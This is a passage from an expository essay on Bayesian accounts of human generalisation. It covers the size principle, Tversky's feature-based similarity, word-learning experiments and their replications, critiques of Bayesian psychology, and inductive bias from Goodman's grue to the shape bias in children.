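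Eight people is a small sample. The model also had advantages because Tenenbaum based its two types of hypothesis on earlier analyses of which digits people find similar, and he could adjust two numbers in the prior. But the reduced versions were special cases of the same model, so their poorer fit is better evidence for the size principle and averaging than the figure of 0.91 alone.

People could tell 16 from 64, so these ratings measured inference, whereas much of Shepard's evidence measured confusion between items. In *Universal generalization and universal inter-item confusability*, Chater, Vitányi and Stewart considered such data a limited start on testing whether generalisation itself follows an exponential curve.

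### Rules and gradients from one sum

Psychologists had often explained results like these with two separate mental systems, one for applying rules and another for comparing new cases with remembered ones. Tenenbaum's model produces both patterns from the same sum, and which pattern appears depends on how much smaller the smallest fitting hypothesis is than the others that fit.

After 16, 8, 2 and 64, "even numbers" has about 1/4,800 of the likelihood of "powers of two". Almost all of the posterior is on "powers of two", so the average nearly matches that hypothesis's prediction of 1 for every member and 0 for everything else. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, the smallest run that fits is 16 to 23, which has eight members. The run from 16 to 24 has nine, so its likelihood is (8/9)⁴, or 0.62, times that of the smaller run. Many other runs have similar likelihoods. The posterior spreads over all of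 them, so the prediction declines gradually, as it did for Shepard's bird.

Further examples sharpen the decline. Let h₀ be the shortest interval that contains all the examples, and let a rival interval be longer by d in total. The rival's likelihood relative to that of h₀ is

L = 1 / (1 + d/|h₀|)ⁿ

Suppose the mother's good berries range in shade from 52 to 60 on some scale, so |h₀| is 8, and the rival range extends five units further at each end, so d is 10. If new berries stay within the narrower range, L, the likelihood of the rival range relative to the narrower one, is 0.20 after two berries, 0.039 after four and 0.0015 after eight. Under weak sampling, L would be 1 in all three cases.

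The spread of the examples also matters. If the shades of four berries cover 30 units instead of 8, L for an interval 10 units longer is 0.32 instead of 0.039. The same extension adds proportionately less to the size of a concept already known to cover a wide range.

L compares only two intervals. To find the probability that a new berry is good, the chick has to average over all of them. Tenenbaum found a simple formula for a chick with no idea of the usual length, whose prior is proportional to 1/s for an interval of length s. Let r be the range of the examples, and let the new berry lie a distance t outside it. An interval of length s can cover the examples from any of s − r positions. Multiplying this by the prior and by the likelihood, 1/sⁿ, and integrating over all lengths above r gives

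∫ (s − r) / sⁿ⁺¹ ds = 1 / [n(n − 1) rⁿ⁻¹]

Intervals that also cover the new berry have to span r + t, so their total has the same form with r + t in place of r. Dividing the second total by the first gives

P(new berry is good | X) = 1 / (1 + t/r)ⁿ⁻¹

The formula needs at least two different examples, because a single one has no range. For a berry of shade 65, five units beyond the examples, the probability that it is good falls from 0.62 after two good berries to 0.23 after four and 0.03 after eight. A learner that added up the new berry's similarity to every good one would instead become more willing to eat it as the number of good berries grew.

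The formula also roughly matches how Tenenbaum's players generalised, although his model for the number game used a different prior. The examples 60, 52, 57 and 55 span a range of 8, so the formula gives a probability of 0.51 for a number two units outside that range and 0.38 for one three units outside. People's ratings fell below 0.5 at about the same distance.

Tenenbaum tested the effects of number and range directly in a separate experiment. He showed six people dots on a screen, told them that each dot gave the insulin and cholesterol levels of a healthy person, and asked them to draw the rectangle of healthy levels. Over 216 trials he varied the number of dots from 2 to 50 and how widely they spread in each direction. People drew their rectangles further beyond the dots when the dots were more spread out, and closer when there were more of them. A learner that kept to the smallest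 rectangle would never have gone beyond the dots, and one that assumed weak sampling would always have gone the same distance. The prior in the formula above gave the right general pattern but made the margin too strictly proportional to the range when there were few dots. A prior with a typical size of 5 units, on a screen 24 units wide, fitted the averages very well.

People can disagree about what a wide spread of examples means, and averaging their answers can hide this. In an experiment that Chater and colleagues describe, Stewart and Chater asked people to classify items that lay between two categories, one more varied than the other. The size principle gives a reason to put such items in the varied category. Some participants did so, but others chose the less varied one. Increasing the difference in variety made some people more likely to choose the varied category and others less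 likely.

### Similarity as shared features

Shepard's maps represent similarity as closeness in a space. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that this works for colours and tones but not for things like faces or countries. Distance is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Shepard's formula for generalisation between two items could not have revealed such an asymmetry, because it multiplies the confusions in the two directions together. Two places near a third also cannot be far apart, but in Tversky's counterexample, Jamaica is like Cuba because they are close geographically, and Cuba is like Russia because their politics were similar, yet Jamaica is not at all like Russia.

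Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features instead. Let A and B be the features of items a and b. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

where A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a group of features is, and θ, α and β are weights that can change with the task. Block letters make a simple example if each straight line counts as one feature. E has four lines, F has three of the same ones, and I has only the upright. With θ = 1 and α = β = ½, the similarity of I to F is 1 − ½ × 2 = 0, while the similarity of I to E is 1 − ½ × 3 = −0.5. Both pairs share one line, but E has more lines that I lacks.

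Tversky's ratio model uses the same ingredients and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

S(a, b) = f(A ∩ B) / [ f(A ∩ B) + α f(A − B) + β f(B − A) ]

Bayesian generalisation from one example is a case of this formula. Each hypothesis is a feature, which an item has if the hypothesis includes it, and the feature's weight is the hypothesis's prior multiplied by its likelihood. If the learner knows that a belongs to the concept, hypotheses that include both a and b raise the probability that b belongs too, and those that include only a lower it. Hypotheses that include only b have no effect, because the example has ruled them out. The probability that b belongs is therefore given by the ratio model with α = 1 and β = 0.

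This explains why generalisation can be asymmetric. In the game with five rules, the probability of generalising from 16 to 10 is 0.09, because 16 belongs to several small sets that leave out 10. The probability of generalising from 10 to 16 is 1, because the only rules that include 10 are "even numbers" and "all numbers", and both include 16. People's judgements about North Korea and China are asymmetric in the same direction, provided that "North Korea is like China" means that what is true of North Korea is probably true of China. The prediction reverses if the sentence is read as an inference from China to North Korea. Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths acknowledge in *Some specifics about generalization* (2001), a reply to critics, that the relation between similarity and generalisation is subtle.

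The Bayesian version also partly explains how features get their weights, which Tversky left open. In his models, f can give any feature any weight. Under the size principle, a feature has more weight if fewer things have it, and this effect grows as examples accumulate. Leaving priors aside, "multiple of ten" has five times the weight of "even number" after the single example 60, and 625 times the weight after 60, 80, 10 and 30.

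In *Exhuming similarity*, Gentner (2001) objected that deriving similarity from Bayesian reasoning misses important facts about how people compare things. She thought it more fruitful to study how comparison suggests hypotheses. Her objection does not affect the mathematical correspondence, but it leaves open whether comparison or Bayesian inference comes first. If people discover a candidate concept only by comparing its examples, the hypothesis space depends partly on similarity and cannot fully explain it.

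### From probability to action

A probability of 0.62 does not tell the chick whether to eat the berry. That also depends on how bad it would be to make each kind of mistake. If p is the probability that the berry is good, eating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false acceptance), and leaving it has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss). Eating is the better choice when the first is smaller, which means when

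p > cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this threshold. *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (Sheng and Ling) gives the simpler form used here, in which correct decisions carry no penalty. If eating a bad berry does nine times as much harm as missing a good one, the threshold is 9/10, so the chick should leave a berry with a 0.62 probability of being good. In Elkan's example, a bank reasonably refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

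The next table applies the threshold to the berries with shades from 52 to 60 and shows how far beyond that range the chick should stop eating.

| Good berries seen | False acceptance nine times as costly | Equal costs | Miss nine times as costly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.9 | 8.0 | 72 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

After four berries, a chick with the same beliefs may rightly stop after 0.3 units or after 9.2. (The figure of 72 is so large because the prior allows for regions of any length. A chick that knew roughly how long regions usually are would stop sooner.) By taking a probability of 0.5 as the natural boundary of people's rectangles, Tenenbaum in effect assumed that both errors were equally bad for them.

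Avoidance alone doesn't show how far someone has generalised, because it depends on how bad they think an outcome would be as well as how likely they think it is. Someone who avoids every dog after one bite may have concluded that most dogs are dangerous, or may have the same beliefs about dogs as everyone else but dread another bite more.

The formula's threshold also depends on accurate probabilities. Sheng and Ling compared the formula with a method that searched past cases for the threshold with the lowest cost. With a standard learning program, the search did clearly better on nine of twelve data sets, probably because the program's probabilities were inaccurate, so that cases it rated at 0.9 did not turn out positive nine times in ten.

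### What the learner has to bring

The model determines how far to generalise from a hypothesis space, a prior and an assumption about sampling, but it does not account for where the hypothesis space and prior come from. Murphy shows how the same numbers can lead to opposite conclusions. If 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400 illustrate a rule in arithmetic, 400 probably belongs with them and 1183 probably does not. If they are healthy cholesterol levels, 1183 is a safer guess than 400.

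This flexibility is useful but makes the model harder to refute, since a researcher could explain almost any behaviour by choosing suitable hypotheses. In *Extending Bayesian concept learning to deal with representational complexity and adaptation*, Lee (2001) therefore called for measures of complexity to constrain the hypothesis space.

Sanjana and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, proposed one way for a learner to judge from a few examples how far to generalise. They used people's similarity judgements to arrange ten mammals in a tree. Each branch gave a cluster, ranging from a single species to all ten, and each hypothesis consisted of one, two or three clusters. The prior favoured hypotheses with fewer clusters, and the likelihood favoured those that covered fewer animals.

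Suppose that a cow and a squirrel both catch a new disease, and that each extra cluster makes a hypothesis 20 times less probable at the start. The hypothesis "all ten mammals" needs one cluster, and "cows and squirrels only" needs two. The two examples are (10/2)², or 25, times as likely under the narrow hypothesis, so after allowing for the prior the odds are 1.25 to 1 in its favour. If another cow catches the disease, the odds rise to 6.25 to 1. Sanjana and Tenenbaum describe the result as an "optimal tradeoff between over- and under-generalization". The learner can tell all ten species apart throughout and is uncertain only about which differences matter for this disease, so this is not quite a trade-off between generalisation and discrimination.

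They tested the model by asking 24 people how likely horses were to get a disease that other animals had. People thought horses slightly less likely to get it after hearing of three chimps with the disease than after hearing of one, and the same was true of the other four species tried. The size principle predicts this, because three chimps suggest that the disease is specific to chimps. A rival theory, in which people go by the example most similar to a horse, predicts no difference. Overall, though, the rival theory predicted people's judgements almost as well as the Bayesian model did.

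The model's success also depended on which tree it used. When Sanjana and Tenenbaum replaced the tree based on people's judgements with the true evolutionary tree of the ten species, the predictions became much worse. A tree derived from how words occur together in texts also gave poor predictions.

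## Do people generalise as the Bayesian account predicts?

Tenenbaum's early tests used a few adults judging numbers and dots. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Xu and Tenenbaum applied the same model to how people learn words. Suppose someone calls a Dalmatian a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. If the next two feps are also Dalmatians, all three meanings still fit, but by the size principle the learner should lean more towards "Dalmatian". Psychologists call this the suspicious-coincidence effect.

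### One fep or three

Xu and Tenenbaum first asked 22 students to help a puppet find things named in its own language. On each trial, the students saw one or three photographs labelled with a new word, then picked other examples from a set of 24. If the word had labelled a Dalmatian, the set contained two more Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals and sixteen vegetables and vehicles. Three trials gave one example and nine gave three. The three examples were either nearly identical (three Dalmatians), of one everyday kind (three different dogs) or of one broad kind (a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig).

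Words like "dog", "pepper" and "truck" are at what psychologists call the basic level, where people most readily name things. The suspicious-coincidence effect concerns how often people extend a word from a Dalmatian to other dogs, or from a green pepper to other peppers. The table gives the percentage of these basic-level items that participants accepted. The children, aged three and four, handled toys. One group of 36 chose freely from the 24 toys, and another 36 answered yes or no as the experimenter held up ten of the toys.

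| Participants | One example | Three nearly identical | Three of one everyday kind | Three of one broad kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 76 | 16 | 91 | 91 |
| Children choosing freely | 31 | 13 | 47 | 53 |
| Children answering yes or no | 40 | 6 | 75 | 88 |

Every group applied the word more narrowly after seeing three nearly identical examples. Varied examples had the opposite effect, so the number of examples alone does not explain the narrowing. Adults extended the word to 9 per cent of the other animals after seeing one Dalmatian, but to 87 per cent after seeing three different animals.

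The yes-or-no experiment also separated the number of examples from the number of times the children heard the word. The experimenter named a single toy three times for some children and named three toys once each for others. Only the second group narrowed the word's meaning. Simply linking the word to the features that occurred with it would not explain this difference, because the features of dogs and of Dalmatians accompanied the word every time in both groups.

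The size of the effect is roughly what the model implies. *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2015) works through an example in which the model's probability of extending the word to a terrier falls from 71 per cent after one Labrador to 12 per cent after three. Each additional Labrador divides the odds by a little over four. If the adults' 76 and 16 per cent are treated as probabilities, their odds also fell by a factor of about four for each additional example.

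After a single example, adults were much more willing than children to extend a new word to the whole basic-level category. Xu and Tenenbaum suggested that adults have learned from long experience that new nouns usually refer to basic-level categories. The researchers multiplied the prior probability of basic-level meanings by a number chosen to fit the adults' answers.

### Side by side or one at a time

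Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) proposed that the effect comes from comparison and memory. Someone who sees three green peppers side by side may notice that they all have a dark patch near the stem, and then reject peppers without one. Someone who sees them one at a time is more likely to remember only their overall colour. If so, whether the examples appear together matters more than how many there are. Outside the laboratory, children seldom see three Dalmatians at once.

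When the photographs appeared together, Spencer and colleagues found the usual effect. Their 19 adults accepted 48 per cent of basic-level items after one example and 11 per cent after three. Another 20 adults saw the three examples one at a time, for a second each. They accepted 31 per cent after one example and 53 per cent after three, reversing the effect. A third group saw six examples in succession and accepted 52 per cent, compared with 40 per cent after one, a difference that could be due to chance. If each example divided the odds by four, as in the Labrador calculation, acceptance should have fallen below 1 per cent after six.

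The model can't reproduce the reversal with any prior, because an example that fits both "Dalmatian" and "dog" can't raise the odds of "dog" relative to "Dalmatian".

In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) noticed that the two teams' procedures differed in other ways. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults saw the single examples first, whereas Spencer and colleagues started their one-at-a-time experiments with the sets of three or six. They also differed in how they grouped the trials and in whether they reused the same new word for a category. Lewis and Frank ran 12 online experiments with 50 people each, varying these three features and whether the examples appeared together or one at a time. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Each number in the table is the result of one experiment, and a positive number means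 that three examples led to narrower generalisation than one.

| Presentation | Single examples first | Sets of three first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together | 1.27, 1.20, 1.10 | 0.02, −0.02, −0.04 |
| One at a time | 1.43, 1.24, 1.27 | −0.43, −0.30, −0.18 |

Both original results appear in the table. The 1.27 and 1.20 in the top row come from exact repetitions of Xu and Tenenbaum's procedure, and the −0.43 comes from an exact repetition of Spencer and colleagues'. The large difference is between the columns. Lewis and Frank combined their experiments with the seven earlier ones and found that the order of the trials changed d by 1.44, while timing, grouping and wording had no reliable effect of their own.

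Lewis and Frank's explanation is that people who have just seen three chilli peppers treat a single chilli pepper on a later trial as the fourth. They then generalise narrowly on the single-example trials too, so there is little or no difference to measure. Spencer and colleagues had tested whether order mattered in two supplementary experiments, with the examples shown together and the sets of three first, and concluded that it didn't. But the gap between one and three examples in those experiments was only 8 and 4 percentage points, compared with 38 in their main experiment with simultaneous examples, which fits Lewis and Frank's explanation. Order can't account for the children's results in 2007, because each child saw either single examples or sets of three.

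Two results do not fit this explanation well. A single pepper with a different name should not count as a fourth example of the earlier word, but changing the name made no difference. Lewis and Frank suggest that participants paid little attention to names they were not tested on. Order also does not explain why people who started with three examples, shown one at a time, generalised so broadly, since they had seen nothing earlier that could have influenced them. Lewis and Frank found this too, and gave a reason they called highly speculative, that sequential examples make the task harder and leave people less certain. Timing therefore seems to matter in some conditions, but showing examples one at a time does not eliminate the effect.

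Seeing photographs a few seconds apart is still very different from meeting a word on separate occasions. *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings* reports experiments in which adults met a new word in a series of different situations, and it always referred to a Dalmatian. Even after five Dalmatians, they tended to take the word to mean "dog". Wang and Truswell (2019), in *Spotting Dalmatians*, found the same preference in children, though the hint "It's a kind of dog" helped some of them reach the narrow meaning.

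Wang and Truswell conclude that learners carry a meaning from one situation to the next, rather than a collection of examples. Someone who settled on "dog" after the first Dalmatian would find every later Dalmatian consistent with that guess and, with no record of the earlier examples, could not notice the coincidence that all of them were Dalmatians. Hypothesis averaging requires the learner to keep considering "Dalmatian" as well. These results suggest that people do this much better when they can see the examples than when they have to remember the alternatives.

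### Children who know more categories

A child who does not distinguish Labradors from other dogs cannot infer that "fep" means Labradors. The model therefore implies that the suspicious-coincidence effect grows as children learn more categories. Jenkins and colleagues confirmed this by simulating 1,000 children and removing one category at a time from their knowledge. They then repeated the yes-or-no experiment with 41 real children and asked the parents which names for the toys each child knew.

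As a group, the children narrowed the word's meaning after three examples, though by less than in 2007. But only the half who knew fewer category names did so. They accepted 26 per cent of basic-level items after one example and none after three, whereas children who knew more names showed no difference. The three Labradors might have looked so alike that children took them for one toy, so Jenkins and colleagues put ribbons on two of them and tested 23 more children. Those who knew fewer names accepted 6 per cent after three examples. Those who knew more accepted 35 per cent, compared with 25 per cent after one, but this increase could be due to chance.

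When the researchers gave the model each child's reported knowledge, it predicted the opposite pattern, with a correlation of about 0.82 between the number of names known and the size of the effect. Replacing adults' similarity judgements with children's own did not solve the problem.

The 41 children were divided by knowledge and by condition into groups of only about ten, so the percentages are rough, although a statistical analysis of both experiments together suggested the same pattern. Parents' reports of the names a child knows are also an indirect measure of the child's concepts, since a child can see that Labradors form a type without knowing what to call them. If the finding is right, the effect disappears as children learn more and returns by adulthood. Jenkins and colleagues consider whether children's knowledge of word forms could explain this. A child who knows "sheepdog" and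 "garbage truck" may have noticed that narrow categories often have compound names, and so expect a short word like "fep" to mean something broader. Xu and Tenenbaum's model did not include that expectation in its prior, although a Bayesian model could.

### A rival built from simulated neurons

Spencer and colleagues described their explanation only in words. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues turned it into a dynamic neural field model, which simulates sheets of interacting neurons, in *Learning Words in Space and Time*. Each object produces a peak of activity at a position that represents its appearance and its place on the screen. Active neurons excite their close neighbours and inhibit others, so the peaks for similar objects shown together sharpen one another. Peaks for objects shown one at a time interact less and stay broader. The model extends a word to a new object if that object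 raises the activity linked to the word above a threshold, which happens more easily with broad peaks.

The researchers fitted both models to Spencer and colleagues' first two experiments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the neural model's typical error was 0.17 and the Bayesian model's was 0.21. They kept the same settings for the experiment with six examples, where the errors were 0.14 and 0.21 respectively. On a measure that penalises adjustable settings, the Bayesian model did worse in that experiment than a rule that gave every item a 50 per cent chance of acceptance. The neural model reproduced the reversal, but the Bayesian model could not.

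This comparison favours the neural model less than it seems to. The neural model had 19 hand-adjusted settings, against two in the Bayesian model, though its good fit to the third experiment suggests that the settings did not merely match noise in the first two. The choice of data is a more serious problem. In both one-at-a-time experiments, people saw the sets of three or six examples before the single examples, so the neural model used timing to explain a difference that Lewis and Frank traced mainly to order. If sequential examples leave broad peaks, people should also generalise broadly when single examples come first, but in Lewis and Frank's three experiments of that kind, people narrowed their generalisations strongly.

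### Does it matter who chose the examples?

The size principle holds only if the examples are drawn from the concept itself. In another 2007 study, Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people take account of this. Participants saw one labelled object. For some, a teacher who knew the word then pointed out two more of the same narrow type. Others chose two more objects themselves and were told that they were right. Everyone ended up with three similar examples, but only the teacher's choices were evidence of where the concept stopped. As the model predicts, people generalised more narrowly from the teacher's examples. The effect was large, with a d of 1.49 for adults and 1.21 for children, but only 14 adults and 24 children took part. Allowing for the margin of error, the d for adults ranges from 0.01 to 2.97.

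Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the experiment five times in 2016 with 1,185 participants in total. The values of d were 0.17, 0.33, 0.45, 0.59 and 0.71. All five are in the predicted direction, though chance could account for each of the first three. The last two experiments used objects that were more uniform within each narrow type, like the original objects. This may have strengthened the effect, because the model predicts a weaker effect when narrow types are less distinct. Combining all seven results, Lewis and Frank estimated a d of 0.53, about a third of the original figure for adults.

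Even that estimate may understate the effect, because the researchers excluded people who chose their own examples and picked objects of a different type. These people no longer had the same evidence as the others, but they were probably the participants most inclined to try a broad meaning. In the largest experiment, this removed 63 people, all from the group that chose its own examples.

Lewis and Frank also cite evidence from outside word learning. Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues found that children discovered fewer additional functions of a toy after a knowledgeable teacher demonstrated one than after a demonstration that seemed accidental. The children apparently assumed a teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing. Daniel Navarro, Matthew Dry and Michael Lee found that adults differ widely in how strongly they assume that examples are drawn from the concept. A model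 that gives everyone the same assumption may therefore fit the average better than it fits any individual.

In *Evidence for the Size Principle in Semantic and Perceptual Domains* (2017), Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths used similarity judgements to test the size principle. The principle implies that, other things being equal, a feature shared by ten items should count half as much towards similarity as one shared by five. They found support for this kind of relationship in diverse data sets. The evidence is broader than Xu and Tenenbaum's but less direct. People might give rare features more weight because they find them more informative in general, without considering how anyone chose the examples.

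### When more examples widen a category

Many experiments on categorisation seem to contradict the size principle, which says that extra examples within the same range narrow generalisation. In these experiments, people learn two or more categories and then decide which one a new item belongs to. A standard kind of model, associated with the psychologist Robert Nosofsky, adds up the new item's similarity to every known member of each category and assigns probabilities in proportion to the totals. Suppose a new berry has a similarity of 0.2 to every berry of kinds A and B that the chick has seen. If the chick has seen two of each, the totals are equal and the probability of A is 0.5. If it has seen eight of A and two of B, the totals are 1.6 and 0.4, and the probability of A rises to 0.8.

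Andrew Hendrickson, Amy Perfors and colleagues examined this conflict in *Sample Size, Number of Categories and Sampling Assumptions* (2019). They found that people respond differently to additional examples in the two tasks, even when the tasks look the same. The effect of the number of examples on generalisation also depended on how people thought the examples had been selected. Neither kind of model naturally explained the results of both tasks.

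Part of the difference makes sense in Bayesian terms. If a chick comes across berries at random and eight out of ten are of kind A, then A is probably more common, which is a good reason to guess A when a new berry could be either kind. If its mother had decided in advance to bring eight of one kind and two of the other, the numbers wouldn't show which is more common. With only one category, there are no counts for a rival kind, and extra examples mainly show how far the category extends. A model that included both kinds of evidence could predict either a wider or a narrower category, depending on how the examples were sampled. Testing it would require an independent measure of how people believed the examples were sampled, because otherwise the model could fit either result.

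### Could any result refute the model?

Critics of Bayesian psychology regard this flexibility as a general fault. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that modellers can adjust the priors, the likelihoods and the penalties for errors until the model matches whatever people did, and that simpler theories often predict behaviour equally well. Jenkins and colleagues made a similar complaint about word learning. They argued that Xu and Tenenbaum's strongest claims lay outside the model, because the researcher chose beforehand whether to assume strong or weak sampling and did not specify what in the learner's mind determined which applied.

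The adjustable preference for basic-level meanings gives the charge some substance. When Jenkins and colleagues fitted the Bayesian model to Spencer's data, the best-fitting strength of this preference was 6 when photographs appeared together and 71 when they appeared one at a time. It is hard to see why the timing of photographs should make anyone's prior preference for "dog" about twelve times as strong. The model's hypotheses were not fully independent of the results either. Xu and Tenenbaum derived them from the adults' ratings of how similar the objects were, which is much better than inventing them to suit the data. But they collected the ratings after the word-learning task and told people to consider the same aspects of the objects that had mattered in it.

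Still, the model could not produce the reversal even with a preference of 71, and it made the wrong prediction about children who knew more categories. These failures count against the charge that no result could refute the model. Lewis and Frank proposed their fourth-example explanation after the results, as Bowers and Davis would expect, but it can be tested. If it is right, the reversal should disappear when each person sees only single examples or only sets of three, a design Lewis and Frank recommended for future work.

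In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* (2012), Griffiths, Nick Chater and colleagues replied that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood the purpose of Bayesian models and had not compared the approach with specific alternatives. The first point is reasonable, because a general framework can be useful even if no single experiment could refute it, but a particular model within the framework still has to be tested against evidence. The later comparison with the neural model was the kind that Griffiths and colleagues had asked for, and the Bayesian model did worse on the data that Jenkins and colleagues chose.

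Matt Jones and Bradley Love raised a different objection in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They argued that much Bayesian work shows only that behaviour looks rational, and neglects the mental processes behind it. Xu and Tenenbaum had deliberately limited themselves to the logic of the learner's problem and did not claim that people carry out the calculations exactly. That is a legitimate aim, but it leaves out the effects of timing and memory. If people narrow a word's meaning when three examples are on the screen together but not when the examples come in separate scenes, the difference has to come from what people notice and remember, because the logic of the problem is the same in both cases.

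Spencer and colleagues' dark patch near the stem illustrates Gentner's objection that comparison may come before Bayesian inference. The patch was not among the categories in Xu and Tenenbaum's model. If a learner notices it only by comparing three peppers, the comparison has created a new hypothesis, which Bayes' rule could not have weighed before. The same is true of relations, which were Gentner's main concern. "Things that pump fluid" can be a hypothesis that includes both hearts and bicycle pumps (if air counts as a fluid), but a learner first has to notice what the two have in common.

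Tenenbaum and Griffiths presented their Bayesian model as uniting Shepard's theory of similarity, which is based on distances, with Tversky's, which is based on features. In *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation* (2022), the philosopher Nina Poth argues that the model unifies the patterns of generalisation those theories were meant to explain, but not their two notions of similarity. On her view, Bayesian inference complements theories of similarity and cannot replace them. Sanjana and Tenenbaum's work on animal diseases fits this view, since their model's success depended on a tree built from people's judgements of similarity.

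## How does a learner know which differences matter?

The Bayesian models generalise sensibly only because their priors favour some concepts over others. Several results from philosophy and mathematics show that a learner needs preferences like these, because data alone can't determine which differences matter.

### Grue emeralds and ugly ducklings

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first examined on or after that date. Because both hypotheses give the observations the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves their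 prior odds unchanged.

"Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but whether a word's definition needs a date depends on the language one starts from. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise, and would find our word contrived. Goodman answered that people extend to new cases the words they have often used in past predictions, but this describes a preference without giving an independent reason for it. "Green" may still be better than "grue", but any advantage it has must come from something other than its fit to the emeralds already seen.

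Satosi Watanabe proved a similar result about how alike objects are in the 1960s. Take a mute swan, a whooper swan and a mallard. Any predicate, however odd, picks out the set of birds it is true of, and there are 2³ = 8 possible sets. The two swans share two predicates, one true of only the swans and one true of all three birds. The mute swan and the mallard also share two, one true of only that pair and one true of all three. In general, any two of n objects share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. This is called the ugly duckling theorem because, by this count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

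The size principle, which gives more weight to predicates that are true of fewer things, does not break the tie, because every pair of birds shares one predicate true of only those two and one true of all three. A learner needs a reason other than size to favour "swan" over "mute swan or mallard". The theorem assumes that all predicates count equally, which is false of any animal whose senses detect some properties and miss others, so it does not show that the resemblance between swans is an illusion.

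In the number game, a player who gave every set of numbers the same prior could not tell which unseen numbers were more likely to fit. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of 1996 showed more generally that all learning methods are equally accurate on cases outside their training data, when accuracy is averaged over every possible way of labelling cases "good" or "bad". On this average, a chick that expects a new berry to be like the most similar berry it has tried does no better than one that expects the opposite.

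The theorems don't imply that all methods work equally well in practice. They average evenly over every labelling, which amounts to assuming a world in which nothing observed is evidence about anything unobserved, and we have no reason to think we live in one. They do imply that a method can beat chance on new cases only if its preferences suit the world it is in. Researchers call these preferences its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. In a Bayesian model, the inductive bias lies mostly in the hypothesis space and the prior.

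### Learning a prior from bags of marbles

Some of this bias can come from experience, as another of Goodman's examples shows. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each contains only one colour, black in some bags and white in others. A single black marble from a new bag is then enough to suggest that the whole bag is black. Goodman called the belief that every bag is uniform in colour an overhypothesis, meaning a belief about which hypotheses to consider for any particular bag.

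Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how Bayesian inference can produce such beliefs. In their model, a number α measures how mixed the bags tend to be. When α is near zero, each bag is almost all one colour, and when it is large, each bag has roughly the same mixture as the whole stack. Suppose black and white are equally common overall. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is also black is

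(α/2 + 1) / (α + 1)

This is 0.99 if α is 0.02, 0.75 if α is 1 and just over 0.50 if α is 100.

Earlier bags provide evidence about α. Suppose a learner draws two marbles from each of 20 bags and each pair matches. The first marble from a bag has an even chance of being black whatever α is, but the second matches it with the probability given by the formula. The 20 matches therefore multiply the odds in favour of α = 0.02 over α = 100 by (0.99/0.505)²⁰, or about 700,000.

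Kemp and colleagues' model starts with vague priors for α and the overall mixture of colours, and averages over their possible values. After training on 20 marbles from each of ten bags of white marbles and ten bags of black, it predicted from a single black marble that 99 per cent of a new bag was black. A version with a fixed prior predicted 75 per cent, and would have done so whatever the earlier bags contained.

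The model also implies that a few examples from each of many categories teach more about categories in general than many examples from each of a few. With 64 marbles, the best way to teach that bags are uniform is to draw two from each of 32 bags. Drawing one from each of 64 bags teaches nothing about uniformity, because no two marbles come from the same bag.

People have different overhypotheses about different features. In 1983 Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked participants to imagine meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar island tribe. Participants estimated that most of the tribe were brown-skinned but that far fewer were obese. They often explained that members of a tribe have similar skin colour but vary in weight. Kemp and colleagues' model made the same distinction after it was given data on 20 imaginary tribes, each uniform in skin colour but mixed in weight.

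### Why children name things by shape

Young children extend a new noun to objects of the same shape more readily than to objects of the same colour or texture, a preference psychologists call the shape bias. *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias* combined 71 studies and found a robust effect overall, although an earlier version of the analysis noted that most of the research was on English-speaking children.

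The shape bias is an overhypothesis because it concerns what members of a category have in common, even when the category is new. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) tested whether children could learn it. Over about two months, 17-month-olds played with two objects from each of four made-up categories and heard their names, such as "zup". The two zups had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The researchers then showed the children one object and asked them to choose another of the same kind from three others, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture.

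When the object came from a category they knew, children chose the shape match 88 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. When it came from an entirely new category, they chose the shape match 70 per cent of the time, at an age when children do not normally show the bias. In a second experiment the figures were 66 and 65 per cent. The trained children also learned many more object names outside the laboratory. They had apparently learned from eight objects which differences to ignore when learning a noun. Kemp and colleagues' model learned the same preference from the same eight objects.

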